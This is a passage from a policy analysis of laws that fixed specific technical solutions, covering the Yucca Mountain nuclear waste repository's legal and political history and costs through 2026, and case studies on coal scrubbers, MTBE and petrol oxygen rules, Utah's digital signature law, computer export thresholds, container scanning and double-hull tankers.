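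These are good reasons, and some of them predate the chlorine-36 findings. DOE had been discussing the guidelines with the public since 1993, so it is hard to claim that it rewrote them simply to save the site from the 1996 result. But the timing damaged the rule's credibility, because DOE was free to drop a disqualifying test after data from the only site the law let it use had made that test look harder to pass. If Hanford and Deaf Smith County had still been under study, DOE could have applied the new test to all three sites, which would have shown more clearly whether the test was better or just easier.

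The same Academy report also led to opponents' biggest victory in court. The Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping the safety calculation at 10,000 years. It expected the highest doses to come later, after the canisters failed, and thought scientists could assess the site for about a million years. EPA kept the 10,000-year limit anyway, arguing that later forecasts were too uncertain. In July 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the limit in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA*, because the 1992 Act required standards "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings. The court upheld the more distant boundary. Because Congress had by then approved the site, the court treated Nevada's complaints about DOE's siting decisions as moot and never ruled on whether Part 963 was lawful.

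EPA issued a replacement rule in 2008. It kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then up to one million years. (An average American receives around 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The ruling had led to limits covering a much longer period, so not all the changes favoured the project.

### From approval to a suspended hearing

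DOE's new rule took effect on December 14, 2001. About two months later, Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham recommended Yucca Mountain to President George W. Bush, who accepted it the next day and sent the recommendation to Congress on February 15, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Nevada formally objected, as the law allowed. Both chambers passed a resolution overriding the objection, and Bush signed it in July.

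The law gave DOE 90 days after that to apply to the NRC for permission to build, but DOE took almost six years. The 2004 ruling had left it without a final safety standard, and redoing the water studies and changing the canister also took time. Congress steadily cut funding, from $572 million in fiscal year 2005 to $288 million in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*.

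The project also needed changes to the statute. In April 2006 the administration sent Congress a bill that would have removed the legal limit on how much waste the mountain could hold, narrowed the environmental reviews and let the federal government override state rules on transporting the waste. DOE said it needed the bill to meet its new goal of opening the repository by 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2006), but Congress did not pass it.

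DOE finally submitted its 8,600-page application in June 2008. The Obama administration took office seven months later and opposed the project. In March 2010 DOE asked the NRC to let it withdraw the application and to bar it from applying for Yucca Mountain again. The NRC's licensing board refused, reasoning that the 1982 Act required a decision on the application and did not let the Secretary cancel that process over a policy disagreement. DOE closed the office that ran the programme that September, and in 2011 the NRC suspended the case, citing its budget.

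South Carolina and Washington State, which both hold large amounts of weapons waste, were among those who sued. In 2013 the appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work, ruling that an agency could not ignore a duty set by statute because the President disliked the policy. But the NRC had only about $11 million left, which the court acknowledged would not pay for a full review.

The money was enough for NRC staff to finish their safety evaluation. In January 2015 they concluded that DOE's application met the NRC's safety rules, including those for the period after closure, but not its requirements on land and water rights. Other federal agencies controlled the land, and Nevada's State Engineer had refused permanent water rights in 2000, finding that they would not be in the public interest. The staff therefore advised against authorizing construction. In 2016 they added a review of the effects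 on groundwater, which they expected to be undetectable or very minor.

Congress had ruled out other sites by naming Yucca Mountain, but it had not given DOE everything it needed to build there. DOE still did not control the land, and a Nevada official could withhold the water.

### Did the evidence stop the project?

Strong evidence supports the view that Yucca Mountain was a political failure. In 2010, DOE's lawyers told the licensing board that the Secretary did not consider the project "a workable option", but was not claiming that the site was unsafe or the application flawed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2011 that DOE had cited no technical or safety reason for ending the project. Nevada's Harry Reid had become Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama had campaigned against the site. In *Nuclear Waste Storage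 Sites in the United States*, the Congressional Research Service attributes the delay to political and legal opposition. StateImpact Oklahoma reported that residents and the Western Shoshone Nation also fought the project.

The 2015 staff review also supports this view, but less firmly than it may seem. Staff judged the site against the rules that EPA and the NRC had written for it, which set no separate limit on how fast water could move, and gave DOE credit for its metal barriers, as those rules allowed. The review also came before the hearing, in which a panel of judges would have heard witnesses and tested DOE's evidence. The board had admitted about 300 challenges to the application, most of them from Nevada, but never heard them. The review is good evidence that the design could meet the rules, but it does not show that the site would have got through the hearing or passed the test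 it originally faced.

It is unknown whether the 1984 rule would have disqualified the mountain. DOE never used the tunnel data to make a formal finding under the rule, and the rule's wording about likely and significant paths left plenty of room for argument. The studies did not establish that the site was unsuitable.

Probably, a lack of acceptance ended the project and new evidence helped make it vulnerable. If DOE had applied within 90 days in 2002 and the NRC had met its three-year deadline, the decision would have come in 2005, under a President who wanted the repository. The missing safety standard and the repeated technical work caused part of the delay that left the case to an administration opposed to the repository. Budget cuts also caused part of it, and Nevada fought the project throughout, so it is impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

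This history suggests that a law naming one solution can fail even when science does not overturn that solution. DOE could adapt to the findings about water by changing the canister and the test, but it had no similar way to adapt to Nevada's refusal. The law let Congress override a state's objection with one vote, which it did in 2002, but Nevada kept fighting the project through the courts, its control over water and its influence in the Senate. The law also provided for ending the project if the energy secretary found the site unsuitable, but Secretary Steven Chu never made that finding.

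A law that allowed other sites might have led to the same fight, since Texas and Washington had also resisted in the 1980s. The Blue Ribbon Commission, which the Obama administration set up to find another approach, recommended in 2012 letting communities volunteer as potential hosts, with incentives. It criticized how Congress had chosen the site but took no position on whether Yucca Mountain was suitable, and it still considered deep burial the most promising method available.

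### What the delay has cost

By September 2025 the government had spent about $7.5 billion on Yucca Mountain and the earlier work on a first repository, and $11.5 billion on the whole waste programme since 1983, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. The fund that reactor owners paid fees into held $51.4 billion. It earned about $1.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, while the programme spent $22 million. The department stopped collecting the fees in 2014, after utilities challenged them in court.

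The government has paid more for failing to take the waste than it spent on the site. Because the Department of Energy (DOE) did not begin collecting spent fuel in 1998, reactor owners have had to store it themselves, and they have sued to recover the cost. By September 30, 2025, they had received $12.2 billion, including $8.9 billion from settlements and $3.3 billion from court judgments, according to DOE's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). DOE estimated that the government still owed between $38.6 billion and $44.3 billion, which would bring the total to between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion.

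The estimate has grown quickly. Cawley (2009), testifying for the Congressional Budget Office that July, put the payments so far at $565 million. DOE then expected the total to exceed $12 billion if it began accepting waste by 2020. The government has now paid that much without accepting any waste under the contracts. Payments had reached $8.6 billion by late 2021, so they averaged roughly $900 million a year over the next four years.

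The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that the Treasury uses to pay claims against the government. Congress does not have to vote on these payments each year, but it would have to vote on money for a new site search. That makes it easier for Congress to leave the law unchanged, even when doing so is expensive.

The 1987 choice does not explain the entire cost. The programme was already behind schedule that year, and a search across several states could also have run late. The estimate depends too on how long reactors keep operating, because a longer life produces more waste to store. Some of the cost does come directly from the statute, which tied the federal storage facility to the repository's licence and so kept DOE from taking the utilities' waste. DOE's current estimate assumes that Congress will amend the Act to permit such storage. If it doesn't, the cost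 could be higher.

### Where things stood at the end of 2026

The first Trump administration asked for money to revive Yucca Mountain in its budgets for 2018, 2019 and 2020, and Congress refused each time. Nobody has requested or provided money for it since, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In January 2026 the second Trump administration's DOE instead invited states to host Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which could make fuel, reprocess it and dispose of the waste. DOE received 28 applications from 26 states, according to *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* in the Pahrump Valley Times. On July 28 DOE named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as the first contenders.

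The applications suggest that many more states will consider taking nuclear waste when they can volunteer and when it brings jobs and investment, which DOE put at up to $50 billion. But applying does not commit a state to taking the waste. West Virginia signed a preliminary agreement in September but withdrew after residents near Harpers Ferry learned that the state had offered a local quarry without consulting them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*. Idaho's governor said he would not accept disposal above the aquifer that supplies much of the state's water.

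On December 1, DOE picked Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma to draft host agreements. WPLN News described Idaho and Louisiana as out of contention, but Idaho's governor's office said its talks were continuing, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). No state had a final agreement. The proposals differ in method. Oklahoma's includes a plan by the company Deep Isolation to drill horizontal holes into the rock as oil companies do, line them with steel and slide sealed canisters into them. Utah wants a campus in a remote part of Tooele County that would include a permanent repository, and its legislators are drafting bills to exempt the area from the state's restrictions on high-level waste.

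None of this changes the federal law. In August a DOE spokesperson wrote that the department expected to need changes to the Act, "namely the Yucca Mountain exclusivity clause" (Pahrump Valley Times, *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*). In November Energy Secretary Chris Wright acknowledged that the campuses would need federal action (KPCW, *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus*, 2026).

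Several bills would amend the Act. Nevada's senators, Jacky Rosen and Catherine Cortez Masto, reintroduced the Jobs, Not Waste Act in August, according to *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (Portuondo, 2026). The bill would repeal the provision that makes Yucca Mountain the only candidate and end the licensing case. The senators had proposed versions in 2018, 2019 and 2024. Representative Susie Lee introduced a House bill to rule the mountain out permanently, according to American Journal News' *O’Donnell says storing nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain is a “complicated question”*. The Nuclear Waste Informed Consent Act would require written consent for a repository from the governor, affected local governments and affected tribes. As of August it had not left committee in either chamber.

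Repealing the exclusivity clause would let DOE consider other sites, but DOE would still need authority to build a repository at one of them. The consent bill would give future hosts a veto that Nevada never had. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Jeff Starling, Oklahoma's former energy secretary, told StateImpact Oklahoma in November that the campus plan had bipartisan support, but the outlet reported that it was unclear whether newly elected lawmakers would back it. DOE's 2008 application for Yucca Mountain is still pending at the NRC.

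## Mandates that evidence or feasibility overtook

A nuclear waste site is an unusual thing to write into a statute, but other technical mandates have fared badly too. Between 1977 and 2007, American lawmakers fixed how power stations should remove sulphur, what petrol had to contain, which electronic signatures courts should trust, how to measure a computer and where to scan a shipping container. New evidence or practical obstacles overtook all five choices.

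### Sulphur removal at coal plants, 1977

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms people's lungs and causes acid rain. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, every new power station of the same type had to meet the same emission ceiling wherever it stood, according to a teaching case from MIT. The EPA had to set a ceiling that plants could meet with the "best system of emission reduction", taking cost into account. For coal, it chose 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu) of heat in the fuel. This standard is grade 1 because utilities could choose how to meet it, either by buying low-sulphur coal, which came mostly from western states, or by burning dirtier coal and installing a scrubber.

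Congress changed the rule in amendments that President Carter signed on August 7, 1977, after nearly three years of work, according to *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). New plants now also had to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide their untreated fuel would have released. In 1979 the EPA set that share at 90 percent, or 70 percent for plants whose final emissions stayed below 0.6 pounds. Utilities could count the sulphur they washed out of coal before burning it, but washing removes too little to reach 70 percent, so in practice every new coal plant needed a scrubber.

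The percentage rule could penalize the cleaner of two plants. Suppose a plant in Ohio burns coal that would release 10 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu. Its scrubber removes 90 percent, so it emits 1 pound and complies. A plant in Wyoming has no scrubber and burns coal that releases only 0.8 pounds. The Wyoming plant emits less but breaks the law, because the rule requires it to remove 70 percent of its 0.8 pounds, leaving 0.24.

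That last figure is the best argument for the rule, because a scrubbed plant burning western coal is very clean. But scrubbers were expensive, and the rule took away the price advantage of low-sulphur coal. According to an EBSCO reference article, this led to conflict between western states and the eastern and midwestern states, which had the most high-sulphur coal. *Clean coal/dirty air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) called the law a "multibillion-dollar bail-out for high-sulfur coal producers" and argued that environmentalists had joined eastern coal interests to pass a rule that might not even clean the air. Because the rule applied only to new plants and made them more expensive, utilities had a reason to keep running old ones without scrubbers.

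Ackerman and Hassler also thought the EPA could have read the 1977 wording to allow untreated low-sulphur coal. Even the utilities that sued over the rule did not argue this. Environmental groups also sued because they thought the EPA had been too lenient, a complaint repeated in the title of *EPA bends to industry pressure on coal NSPS*. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1981.

During the 1980s, concern about acid rain drew attention to the old plants, which produced most of the sulphur dioxide, and railway deregulation made western coal much cheaper to ship east. In November 1990 Congress capped total emissions from power stations at roughly half their 1980 level, gave utilities tradable allowances, and removed the percentage requirement from the statute. About half of the early cuts under the cap came from switching to lower-sulphur coal, the option that the 1977 law had closed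 to new plants.

Congress made the reversal cautiously. The change would apply only as long as new plants had to hold allowances, and the EPA was told not to let future plants emit more than the old standards would have allowed. Some critics still preferred requiring controls directly. Moore (2011), in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, judged the trading programme a failure. He opened with a 1995 speech in which Senator Edmund Muskie, who had written the original Clean Air Act, asked what it cost to turn away from an asthmatic child when the solution to her problem was known.

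The 1977 law named no device, but only one device could meet its standard, and the only relief was a temporary waiver for plants trying innovative technology. It is therefore grade 4 in effect. Congress took thirteen years to undo it, ten of them after Ackerman and Hassler first published their objections in the *Yale Law Journal*.

### Oxygen in petrol, 1990

The same 1990 amendments required that, from 1995, cities with the worst ozone smog sell reformulated petrol, a blend designed to pollute less. It had to produce at least 15 percent less of the vapours that form ozone and of certain toxic pollutants. It also had to contain at least 2 percent oxygen by weight, because oxygen helps fuel burn more completely. Refiners could choose how to meet the emission targets, but the oxygen requirement fixed part of the fuel's composition.

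Refiners could choose which oxygen-rich additive to use (edie, *Expert panel to review use of MTBE and other oxygenates in gasoline*), but in practice they chose between ethanol and methyl tertiary butyl ether (MTBE). MTBE is about 18 percent oxygen by weight, so petrol needed roughly 11 percent MTBE to reach the legal minimum for oxygen. Ethanol contains almost twice as much oxygen, but it absorbs water and is hard to send through ordinary fuel pipelines. Outside the Midwest, where most ethanol came from, MTBE was usually the easier choice.

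MTBE dissolves readily in water and breaks down slowly. When an underground tank leaked, the MTBE travelled farther than the rest of the petrol, and even tiny amounts made drinking water taste like turpentine. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half its water. The EPA's head, Carol Browner, appointed the Blue Ribbon Panel on Oxygenates in Gasoline, an expert panel that published its *Executive Summary and Recommendations* in July 1999.

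The panel found that reformulated petrol had reduced air pollution, in most cases by more than the law required, but that MTBE was more likely than other petrol ingredients to contaminate water. Most problems so far had been with taste and smell, and dangerous concentrations were rare. The panel proposed more than 20 measures to protect water supplies, including better control of underground tanks, according to the EPA's *Final Report on Oxygenates in Gasoline Released by Blue Ribbon Panel* (1999). It also recommended using much less MTBE and asked Congress to remove the oxygen requirement.

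The Blue Ribbon Panel's 13 members agreed "broadly, although not unanimously" on using less MTBE, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel urges less MTBE use in gasoline*. Lyondell Chemical, which made MTBE, wrote a dissent, summarized in the record of the U.S. Senate's 1999 hearing, *Blue Ribbon Panel Findings on MTBE*. Lyondell had an obvious financial interest, but the evidence did leave room for another remedy, since tanks that didn't leak would also have kept MTBE out of the water.

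Browner accepted that MTBE use had to fall, but she could not remove the oxygen requirement herself. She promised to work with Congress on "a targeted legislative solution", according to Bulk Transporter's *EPA Panel Recommends Reduction of MTBE as Fuel Additive*. The Act let her waive the requirement only where it would prevent or interfere with an area's attainment of a national air quality standard, not to protect water.

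In March 1999 Governor Gray Davis ordered California's refiners to phase out MTBE, and the next month the state asked the EPA to waive the federal oxygen requirement. California already had stricter petrol rules than the federal ones, and it argued that its refiners could meet them without added oxygen. To qualify for the waiver, it had to argue that adding ethanol would make the air worse. The EPA refused in June 2001, saying the effect on ozone was too uncertain. A federal appeals court overturned the refusal in 2003 because the agency had not considered the effect on fine particles. The EPA refused again in June 2005.

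Two months later, the Energy Policy Act of 2005 repealed the requirement, immediately for California and the following spring for everyone else. Congress had imposed it fifteen years earlier, and the panel had issued its report six years earlier. In the meantime, several states had banned MTBE, so the oxygen rule effectively required ethanol there. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, had warned of that outcome in *Running On MTBE* and called for dropping the requirement entirely. Congress dropped it only as part of a law that also required refiners to use billions of gallons of renewable fuel, mostly ethanol.

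The oxygen requirement was grade 4 because it specified the ingredient and allowed only a narrow waiver. Congress could repeal it without giving up the clean air goals because the statute set those separately.

### Utah's digital signatures, 1995

Electronic contracts raised a legal question in the 1990s because nobody can sign a computer file in ink. Utah responded with the Digital Signature Act, which the governor signed on March 9, 1995, according to *Misplaced Priorities*. The law relied on public-key cryptography, in which each user has two mathematically linked keys and keeps one secret while publishing the other.

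Signing software computes a short code, called a hash, from a contract's text and transforms it with the signer's private key. The recipient uses the public key to check the result against a fresh hash of the contract. If they match, the text has not changed, and someone with the private key signed it. To let the recipient know whose key it was, the Utah system relied on companies called certification authorities, which checked a user's identity and issued a certificate linking the person to the key. An online database, or repository, listed certificates and showed which ones the authorities had cancelled.

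The Act gave a signature made this way the same legal force as ink on paper if a licensed authority had issued the certificate. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* explains that companies could issue certificates without a licence, but only licensed ones offered the Act's full legal benefits. The Act did not forbid other kinds of electronic signature, but people who used them had to rely on older law and hope a court would accept the signature.

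Several governments drew on the plan at first, including Oregon, Washington, California, Chile and Germany, according to Deseret News' *Utah law making digital waves around world*. Minnesota passed a similar law in 1997 that also used key pairs and licensed authorities, the Minnesota Legislature's text shows.

Legal scholars were less enthusiastic. *Misplaced Priorities* criticized how the Act divided losses. Someone who carelessly let a thief get a private key could be liable for whatever the thief signed, while a licensed authority could limit its liability in advance. That gave ordinary people a good reason not to get a key.

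Few companies sought licences. The mathematics of public-key cryptography remained sound, and websites came to use it routinely to prove their identity to browsers. But most people never obtained certificates for signing contracts. They clicked a button or typed their names instead, which businesses accepted for most purchases. In terms of the three kinds of change, the method failed on acceptance, although the evidence for it stayed strong.

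The Utah Legislature weakened the system with *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000), which changed the state's own duty to act as a certification authority from "shall" to "may". That same year the legislature passed a separate law recognizing electronic signatures of any kind, and Congress did the same nationally with the E-SIGN Act. After that, the 1995 system offered few advantages. Utah's governor signed the repeal on March 10, 2006, effective May 1, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20*.

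On the five-step scale, the Act's legal benefits were at grade 4, because only the legislature could extend them to another method. The duty was much looser, since nobody had to sign electronically, and this limited the damage. Users could legally ignore the official method, whereas a refiner could not legally sell reformulated petrol without oxygen. The Act also left the choice of algorithm open, so if mathematicians had broken one public-key method, users could have switched to another without a vote in the legislature.

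### Computer speed in export law, 1997

The United States restricts exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons. In January 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the rules. It sorted countries into four tiers and raised the performance above which exporters needed a licence, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO 1998). Tier 3 included countries that worried US officials, such as China, India and Russia.

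The rules measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from the design of the processors using a government formula.

Several computers then went to China and Russia without licences, and 17 of them went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, as GAO reported in 1998. Congress intervened through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had to visit the computer after delivery to check who was using it. The President could raise the threshold, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change. At a later Senate hearing, a senator said Congress had wanted to be involved because of China's work on its nuclear weapons.

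The checks had some value. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, the Commerce Department had visited 104 of the computers shipped in fiscal year 1998 and found no problems. Checks still under way had found two computers that a buyer might have diverted to a military user. But 286 shipments still awaited a visit, nearly two thirds of them to China. Exporters had also submitted 938 planned sales for review under the new procedure.

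Meanwhile, ordinary computers kept getting faster. The executive branch proposed raising the limits in July 1999, according to GAO, and kept raising them afterward. Congress shortened the waiting period to 60 days in 2000. In January 2002 the President raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's report that year. The new threshold was about 27 times the top of the 2,000 to 7,000 range that Congress had asked GAO to study in 1997.

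Raising the threshold could not fix the flaws in MTOPS. In December 2000 GAO reported that government experts and industry representatives both considered it an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed licences. The formula did not reflect new processor designs, so two machines with similar scores could differ greatly in useful speed. It also ignored clustering, in which users link many small computers to work on one problem.

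Under the 1997 threshold, a buyer could have ordered 100 computers rated at 1,900 MTOPS each without any of them requiring notice, although their combined rating was 190,000 MTOPS. Linked computers lose time exchanging data, so they would be slower than a single machine with that rating on many problems, though not all. A Commerce Department advisory committee had considered three replacements for MTOPS, but none solved the clustering problem, because each machine still looked harmless on its own.

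In 2006 the government changed the measure to Weighted TeraFlops, which counts trillions of high-precision calculations per second and gives more weight to processors designed to work on many numbers at once. The 1997 law still governed the change. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report did not fully address what Congress had asked for. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* had noted that lawmakers might introduce bills to repeal the computer controls.

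The threshold was closer to grade 2 than to grade 4, since the President could change it after a delay. The verification duty was more rigid because the statute imposed it. The new measure came more than eight years after the 1997 law and more than five years after GAO's warning, even though the executive could adopt it without a new act of Congress. Training-compute thresholds in AI laws may similarly stop tracking capability.

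### Scanning every container abroad, 2007

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, lawmakers feared that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in a shipping container. A 2006 law asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to test scanning in foreign ports and expand it once the technology met conditions such as a low rate of false alarms and little disruption to trade. In August 2007 Congress made scanning mandatory without waiting for the technology to meet them. The U.S. Code's *Screening and scanning of cargo containers* section bars containers loaded at foreign ports from entering the country unless they were scanned before loading, a rule set to take effect no later than July 1, 2012.

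The law requires radiation detectors to find nuclear material and imaging machines that use X-rays or gamma rays to show what is inside the container. Both scans must happen at a foreign port before loading, because a bomb could go off in an American harbour before anyone inspected the container.

DHS can delay the requirement for particular ports, two years at a time, if at least two of six conditions apply. These include that suitable systems are not for sale, raise too many false alarms, do not fit in the port or would seriously slow trade. The 2006 law had required the technology to pass almost the same tests before DHS expanded its use. By 2007, failing them had become a reason to postpone a duty that would otherwise start automatically.

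GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2022) reports that the government began a trial in 2006 of scanning all US-bound cargo at a few foreign ports, but all except one went back to checking only suspicious containers. Staff in the United States now run the scanning at the remaining port remotely. A new generation of radiation detectors never worked well enough for DHS to use, and the programme ended in 2012, according to *Johnson latest DHS secretary to waive 100 percent cargo screening mandate*.

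The DHS secretaries in office at the 2012 and 2014 deadlines both openly rejected the requirement to scan every cargo container. Before the first deadline, Janet Napolitano said that "we at this point are not going to insist on that", according to Security Magazine's *US no longer mandating 100 percent screening of cargo containers*. On May 2, 2012, she told Congress that she was delaying the requirement for two years because of its effect on trade and the lack of space in foreign ports. A congressional conference report on the department's 2010 budget had already described the goal as not feasible, according to FreightWaves' *DHS waives deadline for 100% box scans*. Napolitano's successor, Jeh Johnson, extended the delay in May 2014 and called full compliance "highly improbable, hugely expensive", SecurityInfoWatch reported.

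In *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas* (2016), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that scanning containers at all 453 foreign ports that load them for the United States would cost $22 billion to $32 billion over ten years. Using only the 121 busiest ports would cost $12 billion to $22 billion, but shippers would have to reroute some cargo. The existing approach, which X-rayed about 5 percent of containers, would cost $1.3 billion. Other countries might also demand that the United States scan its own exports, which could roughly double the cost.

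The mandate also relied on the agreement of more than 100 countries and hundreds of port operators, which Congress could not order. CBO thought scanning everything would improve the chances of finding a weapon, but could not say how much the overall risk would fall, because smugglers could use trucks, tunnels or private boats. Imaging every container at American ports instead would have cost only $4 billion to $8 billion and needed no foreign agreement, but a bomb could still have exploded in the harbour.

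After DHS delayed the requirement a third time in 2016, some House Democrats argued that newer technology had made it practical, according to FreightWaves' *U.S. lawmakers say with new technology, it's time to inspect all inbound*. In a letter to Johnson published by AAFA (2014), a clothing and footwear association, dozens of industry organizations urged Congress to repeal the requirement. The port authorities' association, AAPA, pointed out that only Congress could repeal it and predicted that DHS would keep postponing it every two years.

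That third delay ran until July 2018. The law allows extensions of only two years at a time, so suspending the duty to the end of 2026 would take further extensions in 2018, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026. In October 2018, Congress told DHS to seek better scanning technology for domestic ports but left the overseas requirement in place. GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) described a system that still picks out high-risk containers, with US officers working with 61 foreign ports.

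The mandate is grade 4. It specifies the kind of equipment and the place, and DHS can postpone it but cannot accept an alternative. Scanning every container in Los Angeles would not satisfy it. The United States has not enforced the mandate in the nineteen years since Congress passed it.

### Four ways such laws fail

How these laws failed depended largely on what officials could change without a new statute. Officials who control the tests but not the choice of solution can rewrite the tests to fit that solution, as happened at Yucca Mountain. Export officials similarly kept raising the speed limit for computers, then changed the unit used to measure speed.

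If officials can postpone a duty but not replace it, the duty can stay on the books unenforced. The container law shows how this can suit everyone involved. Lawmakers can say that they required full scanning, shippers avoid the cost, and DHS carries on with a method it prefers. To repeal the requirement, lawmakers would have to vote against scanning for nuclear weapons. The disadvantage is that nobody has to decide whether scanning at American ports, or some other plan, would be worth the money.

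When a mandate binds private companies, they have to follow it until it is repealed. Refiners had to keep adding oxygen to petrol for years after experts advised against it. Repeal can also depend on those who benefit from the mandate. High-sulphur coal producers gained from the scrubber rule, and ethanol producers gained from the oxygen rule once states banned MTBE.

Finally, another law can override the mandate without repealing it. Utah's 2000 law and the federal E-SIGN Act gave people a legal way to sign without certificates, so the 1995 Act mattered little even before the state repealed it. This is probably the least harmful of the four, but it works only if the old law does not forbid the alternative.

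The table gives the method lifetime and the amendment lag for each mandate. The lifetime depends on which evidence counts as decisive. The table uses Ackerman and Hassler's 1980 article for sulphur, the 1999 panel report for petrol, Utah's more general law of 2000 for signatures, GAO's December 2000 report for computers and Napolitano's 2012 letter for containers. Ackerman and Hassler's conclusions were disputed, and a later date would shorten the lag for sulphur. All five cases are failures, so they can show how long a correction takes but not how often mandates need one.

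| Mandate | What the law fixed | Grade | What changed | How the law responded | Method lifetime | Amendment lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur removal, 1977 | A percentage cut that only scrubbers could achieve | 4 in effect | Western coal got cheaper; old plants proved the larger problem | Congress replaced it with a cap in 1990 | 3 years | 10 years |
| Oxygen in petrol, 1990 | At least 2% oxygen by weight | 4 | MTBE got into drinking water | Two refused waivers, then repeal in 2005 | 9 years | 6 years |
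| Utah digital signatures, 1995 | Legal benefits for one kind of signature | 4 for the benefits; use was voluntary | Few people wanted certificates | More general laws in 2000, repeal in 2006 | 5 years | 6 years |
| Computer exports, 1997 | A speed threshold in MTOPS | 2, with a delay | New processors and clusters made MTOPS misleading | Higher thresholds, then a new measure in 2006 | 3 years | 5 years |
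| Container scanning, 2007 | Two kinds of scan at foreign ports | 4 | Cost, port space and foreign consent stood in the way | Repeated two-year delays, no repeal | 5 years, never enforced | 14 years so far |

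## Mandates of a named design that lasted

Congress has also mandated specific designs that lasted. It required double hulls on oil tankers in 1990 and airbags in cars in 1991. Both requirements are still in force, even though some early double-hulled ships were unstable and early airbags killed children.

### How a double hull keeps oil in

Most tankers built before 1990 had a single layer of steel between the oil and the sea. A double-hulled tanker has two layers, with a gap between them that stays empty when the ship is loaded and usually holds seawater as ballast when it isn't. If a rock tears the outer layer, the oil stays in unless the damage reaches the inner one. This has worked in a number of accidents, according to the *Double Hull Tanker Review* by PWSRCAC, an Alaskan citizens' council. But a double hull doesn't make a ship less likely to run aground.

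Widening the gap between a tanker's two hulls can greatly reduce the chance of a spill. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) published calculations for a very large tanker by Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that certifies ships. In a grounding, a 2-metre gap gave a 42 percent chance that no oil would escape, and a 3.9-metre gap gave 86 percent. In a collision, a 3-metre gap at the sides gave only about a 20 percent chance.

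Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Ships ordered from June 30 of that year needed double hulls, and older ships had to leave US waters on a schedule based on age and size. Single hulls were allowed until January 1, 2010 at the latest, or 2015 if the ship had a double bottom or double sides, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping*. Vessels under 5,000 gross tons may instead use any containment system that the government finds as effective as a double hull, so for them the law is grade 3. For larger ships it is grade 4, because there is no equivalence clause and the Coast Guard could not exempt them, though the Navy could grant waivers for national defence.

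### What the spill studies measured

The strongest competitor was the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides but a single bottom. A horizontal deck divides each cargo tank into upper and lower tanks, so that water pressure helps keep the oil in if the bottom tears. The bottom of DNV's very large tanker sat 20.8 metres below the surface, where the sea pushes up about as hard as a 24.8-metre column of typical crude oil pushes down. An undivided tank might hold oil 29 metres deep, and if its bottom tore, oil would pour out until the level had dropped by about 4 metres. If a deck capped the lower tank at 12 metres, the oil there would press down less than half as hard as the sea pushed up, and water would flow in instead.

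To compare designs, DNV calculated how much oil different ships would spill on average if they suffered the hull damage recorded in past accidents. It assumed 40 collisions for every 60 groundings. In this table, 100 would mean as much oil as a standard single-hull tanker loses.

| Ship size (tonnes of cargo and supplies) | Grounding speed | Double hull | Mid-deck with double sides |
|---|---|---|---|
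| 240,000 | 5 knots | 33 | 32 |
| 240,000 | 10 knots | 26 | 23 |
| 40,000 | 5 knots | 68 | 57 |
| 40,000 | 10 knots | 43 | 36 |

The mid-deck looks slightly better throughout, but its figures are less reliable. The council's committee derived them from partial results for other designs, assuming that tides, swell and the ship's movement would not upset the balance of pressure. Some members watched films of a small plastic model and still doubted that the design would work at full speed. The double hull also has the advantage of often preventing a spill entirely. DNV expected ships with double bottoms to spill nothing in about 85 percent of groundings, whereas a single bottom always lost some oil.

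The council found that no design was best in every accident, but it rated the double hull among the most cost-effective, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* (1991). *Probabilistic evaluation of tankship damage in collision events*, a later paper that used a computer model of collisions, ranked double hulls first and the mid-deck design close behind.

*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) later analysed real accidents that the Coast Guard had investigated between 2001 and 2008. On average, a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for tank barges. The tanker result is within the range of 32 to 74 percent that DNV's figures had implied. However, it is hard to separate the hull's effect completely from that of other improvements in newer ships.

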